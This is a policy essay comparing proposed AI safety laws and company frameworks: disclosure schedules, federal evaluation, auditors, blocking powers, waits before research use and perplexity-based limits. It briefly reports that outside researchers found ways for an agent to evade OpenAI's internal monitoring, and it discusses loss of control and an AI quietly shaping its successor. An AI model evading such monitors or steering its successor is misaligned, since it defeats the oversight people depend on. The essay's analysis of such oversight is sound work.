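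When outsiders learned about Larch, which staff begin using on March 1, would depend on the details of the rule. If it covered models that had been in internal use for more than 20 days, Larch would appear in the March 31 report, a month before its launch. If it required more than 30 days, Larch would miss that report by a day and first appear in the June 30 report, two months after its launch. A report due within a month of release would arrive by the end of May.

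Researchers who favour a fixed schedule argue against requiring the report before internal use begins, even though the danger begins then too. They say the rush would be worse, because staff want a new model at once. They also say the starting point would be hard to identify as training and internal use become more complicated, and that companies would strongly resist disclosing products they had not announced.

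The drawback of periodic reports is that they always describe the recent past. If reports come every 91 days and models enter internal use at random times, a model will be in use for about 45 days on average before the next report, and some for almost 91. The researchers therefore suggest that safeguards be good enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the following six months.

Faster research uses up that margin. If progress is twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 91 days bring as much change as 182 used to, and companies would have to report about every six weeks to keep the public equally well informed. The proposal calls for more frequent reports if AI greatly speeds up research. But SB 53 and the July bill both let a developer replace the quarterly schedule for summaries with another reasonable one, which makes it easier to report less often.

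### A federal evaluation without a veto

Companies would still evaluate their own models under any of these schedules. On June 2 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the government test the most capable models itself. Developers would have to submit these models to CAISI before public release. CAISI would study each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. This resembles the advisory role Helen Toner suggested a month earlier, except that participation would be compulsory.

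The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the limit is 30 days and Larch's developer submits the model on April 1. If CAISI finds by May 1 that a simple prompt defeats the safeguards, the company can either repair them or sell Larch anyway and defend that choice publicly. If CAISI has not finished by then, Larch goes on sale without anyone outside the company knowing about the weakness.

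An agency as small as CAISI might often run late. In the earlier example, four developers apply at once and one team spends 21 days on each model, so the team would finish only the first within 30 days. The other three models would go on sale without a complete evaluation. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI money, classified computing power and freedom to hire before the duty begins. That is sensible, but the duty might then not begin for years.

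The evaluation would depend on a public release, so it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's blueprint covers internal models separately, through periodic assessments of the most advanced developers by organisations certified by CAISI. These would examine highly capable internal deployments, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The blueprint's reporting rule is narrower and covers only critical incidents "involving deployed models". Unless "deployed" includes internal use, OpenAI would not have had to report an episode like the one it faced six weeks later.

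OpenAI has an obvious interest in a system that leaves the final decision with developers and replaces state laws on the same risks. Some of its other proposals would burden the company, including annual audits and the publication of unfavourable findings.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework or whether the framework is good enough. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and pass an audit that checked only compliance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act treats the two questions separately. It would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee could not depend on the result.

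The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier, an organisation licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill would therefore license inspectors rather than models. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it would change, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. The company would publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

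If a verifier concluded between reports that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to say so within seven days. It would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it thought a catastrophe was imminent.

A verifier may still be reluctant to upset the company that pays it. It could lose its licence under the bill if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. But victims could sue it only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Accountants who approve false accounts usually face more legal risk. The standard verifiers apply is also loose. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

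Outside experts mostly welcomed the checks. In a reaction published by Capitol Releases, one expert at the Carnegie Endowment said federal third-party evaluation could give "actual insight" into companies and their internal deployments. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less favorable.

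Larch's developer would need only the yearly audit. An auditor working in October might find that the company had skipped one of its own tests in April, but by then customers would have been using the model for five months.

Two companies have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

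An evaluator working on site at Larch's developer could have observed the model in operation in March. But a company that invites evaluators can also end their access, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite them. The White House has begun to press companies that don't. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

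### How disclosure worked in 2026

It is hard to tell how well companies have complied with SB 53, partly because the law keeps some of the evidence confidential. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a report for each new model. But the summaries of internal risk and the incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the office's first public summary of incidents, which will be anonymized, is not due until 2027. The published frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed anything, because many developers had such policies before it took effect. Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue in *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie report, that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

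Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders examined what a company had told the public. In August Anthropic published a risk report that covered automated research, and METR's review found that the report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. Readers who relied on the report would have underestimated the figure most important to the argument about internal deployment. In November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for such acceleration, but it based this on expected progress, so METR's criticism may not have prompted the announcement.

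Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT‑6 Astra, although nobody had the power to order the change.

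The two cases support different arguments for outside checks. Anthropic had the relevant data but gave an account of it that METR thought too mild, while OpenAI may not have known about some of the gaps in its monitoring. Stricter penalties for false statements would do little about unknown gaps, since a company can honestly report that a faulty system is working. Both companies agreed to an inspection, so their cases are weak evidence about other companies.

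Redactions limit what outsiders can learn. Anthropic said that the evidence it kept out of METR's published assessment could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would show others how to do the same. But outsiders then have to trust METR's result without seeing all the evidence. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. The July federal bill would also give the government the full version and let officials challenge redactions in the verifiers' reports, with a decision due in 30 days.

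Companies have disclosed incidents more slowly than the planned laws would require. OpenAI took days to admit its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took months to reveal the false tip to the Philadelphia police, partly because it had not noticed the tip. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, wrote that AI companies "have not been fully transparent" about such incidents with unreleased models. They wanted mandatory audits and government-written safety standards.

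### Whether a report can stop a release

The same letter argues that transparency is not enough without binding standards, which is the main objection to relying on disclosure. A developer could publish an alarming report about Larch, start selling the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53.

How much a licence adds to disclosure depends on what developers do with bad results. In the earlier example of 40 covered models a year, two of them dangerous, a licence based on a good test would stop an average of 1.6 dangerous models a year. If developers hold back or repair a share *v* of the models that fail, disclosure alone stops 1.6 × *v*, and the licence adds 1.6 × (1 − *v*). When *v* is 0.75, the licence stops 0.4 more dangerous models a year, or two every five years. When *v* is 0.95, it stops one more about every 12 years. The licence adds less as developers become more careful,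 but any waiting time it imposes still applies to all 40 models.

Nobody knows the value of *v*. Anthropic chose to give Mythos only to selected partners, so *v* is not zero. OpenAI's hurry after Google's success with Gemini 3 suggests that competition lowers it. It probably also varies between companies, and an average would hide a developer that ignores every warning. Supporters of disclosure therefore rely on other pressures to make a reckless release unattractive.

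Liability is one reason for a developer to hold back a dangerous model, since it may have to pay for the harm. A published evaluation makes a lawsuit easier to win, because it shows that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI's blueprint says that companies should have no "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Say that Larch has a 5 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and that its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $2.5 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $500 million of it. It would earn $1.2 billion from the model in 120 days, so it would still profit from the release. Liability works much better for harms that a developer could afford to pay for, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that leaves no functioning courts.

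Government purchasing can add some pressure on developers to have their systems evaluated. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. As written, the proposal requires only that a system be evaluated, though an agency could also consider the result. Losing federal sales would matter much more to a company that sells mainly to the government than to one with millions of private subscribers.

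Publicity has worked at least once, if OpenAI improved its monitoring partly because METR was going to publish. But that fix was fairly cheap and didn't require the company to give up a product. There is no comparable example of a developer cancelling a profitable launch because its own report had alarmed the public. Readers also need to understand the report, and most customers may learn very little from a table of cyber scores that a bank's security team could find very informative.

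Emergency powers are the most direct answer. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, as much as Larch would earn, and wilful ones would be crimes. With this power, a transparency law could also block models, though most releases would still need no permission.

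Disclosure and emergency powers depend on each other. The secretary can act in time only if somebody has told the government about the danger, and a report published on launch day leaves no time. The bill's quarterly summary of internal risks would give officials a month's notice of Larch, but a company could train and release another model between two summaries, before officials had heard of it. If the company published the weights, an order issued the next day would come too late to recall the copies.

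The word "imminent" would also limit the power. The danger from a flood of working cyberattacks might quickly count as imminent, but the danger from an AI that quietly influenced the design of its successor might never do so, even if the eventual harm were much worse.

The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June, but officials could still send one if they again cited the danger of foreign military-intelligence use.

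## Why other safety researchers and developers want a power to block

Many safety researchers, and at least one leading developer, want a broader version of the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Some called for full licensing in 2023. Others would allow most releases without permission but give the government legal authority to stop a dangerous one. They fear irreversible harms, expect competition to push companies into releasing too early, and do not want the company that profits from a model to make the final decision about its safety.

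### What disclosure leaves undone

Switching off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, but if a customer had already used a model like it to design a pathogen, the design would still be on the customer's computer. Officials who hold back a safe model for too long can still release it, but they may be unable to reverse the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if criminals attack a hospital while its defenders wait for better tools. But a society can survive many losses of that size, and it might not survive an engineered pandemic.

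Competition makes it expensive for a developer to hold back alone. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Larch and a rival each find a danger in their own model that takes 30 days to fix. Each expects to bear $100 million of the harm if it releases without the fix. A developer that waits while the other releases loses 30 days of sales, worth $300 million at Larch's $10 million a day. If both wait, their sales are only delayed by a month, which costs each perhaps $10 million. Both would be better off if both waited, but each does better by releasing, whatever the other does. A government that can block both models can make both developers wait.

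Anthropic has tried to counter this pressure by example, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so getting companies to compete to match them does not justify a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei now also wants laws that bind every company.

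Liability does little to deter a developer from risking damage far beyond what it could pay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that a power to block has "many huge problems", including contested judgements that cannot be settled with the current science of risk assessment. Lifland still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. This support is notable because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose blog published the most developed argument against delaying release.

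### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had not asked for more. In 2023 and 2024 it thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Binding rules written then could have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

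Amodei writes that when Anthropic's safety policy set fixed requirements for future models, the ones that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out. A company can rewrite its policy, but changing a law is much harder, so Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He saw transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for more precise rules later.

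Amodei thinks Mythos provided that evidence. Its ability to find software flaws showed that AI models could threaten banks and infrastructure. He expects that biological risks may come next, followed soon by serious risks from autonomous AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside the essay, concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

This reasoning works well for cyberattacks but less well for loss of control. If legislators should wait until they know what a risk looks like and how to test for it, it is still too early to legislate on misaligned models. A supporter of blocking can reply that an uncontrollable AI might leave no time to legislate after the evidence arrived, but that was also a reason not to wait in 2024.

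Amodei would base the new rules on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Frontier models would have to undergo technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he would not write those rules yet.

### How Anthropic's framework would work

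The detailed framework Anthropic published with the essay limits the tests to four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test their own models and publish the results. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator, who would see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and publish their own judgement.

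A company choosing its own evaluator might look for the one least likely to cause trouble. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. It says a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. Reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology, who marked up OpenAI's June blueprint, similarly said that with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry that has yet to be built.

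Anthropic's main option for blocking models would let an agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

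The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk and require it to sue for any remedy. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic offers these as options and says legislators could start with a lighter version.

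Suppose Larch's evaluator had only two days with the model in April, and Larch went on sale on May 1. The agency could argue in court that the evaluation was inadequate, but the usual remedies would be a fine or a ban on the developer's next model. Larch would stay on the market except in an extreme case. Much of the framework therefore operates after release, which works for penalising a developer that neglects its duties but is a poor defence against irreversible harms. To prevent those, a law would have to require the independent evaluation before launch.

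By October the company had a draft bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, which relies on a copy Politico obtained, evaluators would report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. To be blocked, the model would have to threaten at least $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

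Any fixed threshold excludes damage just below it, including the one TechSpot mocks because $999 million of damage would not count. It matters more that the grounds for blocking leave out automated research, which most worries the safety researchers who oppose release licensing. A judge applying the draft would need evidence that such research threatened one of the three listed disasters, and by then a misaligned successor might already exist.

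### Vetting at launch and approval in stages

The mandatory vetting in Sexton's memo for Third Way would happen before launch, which protects better against permanent harm than a lawsuit over a model already in use. But officials would have to clear every covered model, including the safe ones, so an understaffed agency would cause the delays that opponents of licensing expect.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring the largest AI projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador expects five main difficulties: dealing with companies that deploy without permission, deciding what makes a model ready, running reliable experiments, exempting safe models early, and keeping the burden low.

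At Salvador's first gate, officials have no finished model to test. They can examine the company's security, its plans for containing agents and its record with earlier models, the things that went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. At the second gate, they can test the model. But if "deployment" means only release to customers, the company's staff could use the model freely between the two approvals, the period that most worries opponents of a release licence.

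### Rules for the period before release

Amodei's November essay addresses that period by calling for a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and for outside evaluators who work inside every frontier company. It would let the government block training and internal deployment as well as releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. These proposals go much further than the October draft.

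Amodei also proposes that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement before AI can build its successors without people understanding the process. Lifland supports such a wait but wants a longer one.

Larch finishes training on March 1 and goes on sale on May 1. With a 60-day wait, the developer could use it for capabilities research from April 30, the day before the launch. With a 90-day wait, customers would have Larch for 29 days before the company's own researchers could use it for that purpose. A release licence, by contrast, delays public access without restricting the researchers.

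Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which for Larch would end on March 15. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) lists pausing model launches among the company's other voluntary steps. A pause in launches protects against misuse by outsiders, but if it lasts longer than the 14 days, the company's researchers get each new model well before the public does.

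A new California bill, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, would require such a wait. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the largest developers could train it further, test it, sell it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill would also cap the share of computing power they spend on such research. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

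### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI would limit how capable models become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. They propose limits that change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, reads this as an elaborate way of having no limits.

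The criticism is fair if developers judge their own safeguards and can always move the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a more definite commitment, in which developers agree not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

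Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*_*i* at each of *N* positions, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*_1 + ln *p*_2 + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*

A lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. Such a limit could therefore apply before anyone had designed a test for the dangerous ability, and it would work equally well for a model that was never sold.

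Davidmanheim points out that log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum in the formula comes to −910 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other splits it into 1,820, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 would stop only the second company. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

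Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the idea but explains that perplexity is measured on the base model, before later training. Reinforcement learning could make the finished system much more capable without changing the official figure, so Pachocki is right to want other measurements as well. The limit would also be a commitment among developers, so it would give officials no power to stop a company that broke it.

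The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it can hold back | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Third Way's memo | Public release | The model passes mandatory vetting |
| *Certified Safe* | Large-scale training, then deployment | A regulator approves each stage |
| Anthropic's October draft | Release of a model that threatens a listed catastrophe | A judge decides |
| Amodei's November wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
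| California's SB 27 | Use of a new model to automate frontier research | A set period passes after the last change to the weights |
| Pachocki's common limits | Development past an agreed level | Developers reach an agreed safety milestone |

### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei says the main reasons for the delay were to better protect the model's weights and to improve alignment. He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

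The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying Anthropic's run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run with better methods.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives the delay to two earlier milestones.

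| Wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both waits are much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down. The two sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

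The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only when capabilities arrive, not whether Anthropic's next model will be harder to steal or better aligned, which were the purposes of the delay. Six weeks of security work could be well worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But the figure suggests that a government that blocked a release without restricting research would hardly slow AI development. A much better argument for blocking is that it would prevent misuse.

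### Checking what happens inside a company

Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether staff are using it for research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are a better safeguard, though the company invited them.

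In the LessWrong proposal *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a more systematic check through a compulsory audit trail. Developers would save versions of a model throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a fixed period afterward, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though the company could keep training. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

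This would work well for models that change every day. If Larch's developer filed a new version daily and the wait was 10 days, staff could use the March 1 version on March 11 and the March 2 version on March 12. They would always have a recent model, and there would have been time to test it.

A hash proves that a particular version existed when the company filed it, but not that every version in use has been filed. To check that, the auditor would also need records from the company's computers, or staff on site who could compare the models in use with those on the list.

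Amodei's waiting period would be harder to check than annawang's, because it forbids only using a model to make future models more capable. Amodei notes that AI already contributes to AI development in many mundane ways, such as writing code to filter data. An inspector would have to decide which of these uses improved capabilities, and some safety research does that too. Banning every use except safety testing, as annawang's wait does, would raise fewer such questions but cost the company more.

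### Developers in other countries

A power to block American models removes the temptation to rush only among the companies the law covers, so a foreign rival could still gain from releasing first. If that rival published the weights of a comparable model, people who wanted to misuse the American one could download the foreign one instead. Open models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, so a block aimed at hackers might not help for long.

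Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and about two thirds of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. They might slow somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to distil. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

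Lifland doubts that this would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead could cover. The United States should therefore, in Lifland's view, pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The disagreement is more about the length of the delay than the power to block, because the present lead is long enough for a wait of a few weeks, while a wait of several years requires a treaty.

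### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, the company exaggerates the danger to win rules that only large developers can afford to follow.

Anthropic does have something to gain. It already publishes risk reports and has let outside evaluators work in its offices, so a law requiring both would require less new work from it than from a rival that does neither. Its October draft would also stop other federal bodies from suspending a model, which would protect it from another order like the one in June.

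Several of its other proposals are odd choices for a company trying to protect itself from competition. Its thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and it wants fines that rise with global revenue, so the largest developers would pay the most. It opposes a federal law that would override stronger state rules, unless that law is at least as strict as its own framework, and Amodei does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single federal rule and immunity for those who followed it.

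Legislators can ask whether each rule would make sense if a competitor had proposed it, without having to settle Anthropic's motives. The tests for biological and cyber danger would still make sense, but the clause that takes power away from every other agency deserves more suspicion.

### Opponents of licensing who could agree

Embedded evaluators and a wait before research use would address Helen Toner's concern about internal use without delaying public release. Amodei's November plan would still conflict with her position because it gives officials the power to block releases, though the conflict would be smaller if they rarely used it.

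Lifland accepts most of the plan, including the power to block. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's earlier warning against delaying release without also slowing development and internal deployment. But Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for research than let officials decide whether each model's safeguards match its abilities. A cap does not require a test for misalignment, which nobody has.

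The private auditors Dean Ball proposes resemble Anthropic's licensed evaluators, so Ball and Anthropic might agree on who should inspect a company even if they disagreed about what should happen after an inspection. Free-market critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson have less reason to accept any of this, since making companies wait before using a model for research would slow innovation more directly than a release licence does.

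Which parts get through a legislature matters a great deal to the safety researchers. A power to block releases is familiar and easy to explain, while companies would probably fight hardest against limits on their own research. If Congress passed the power to block releases but dropped the limits on research, it would enact the arrangement that Toner and the AI Futures Project warned about.
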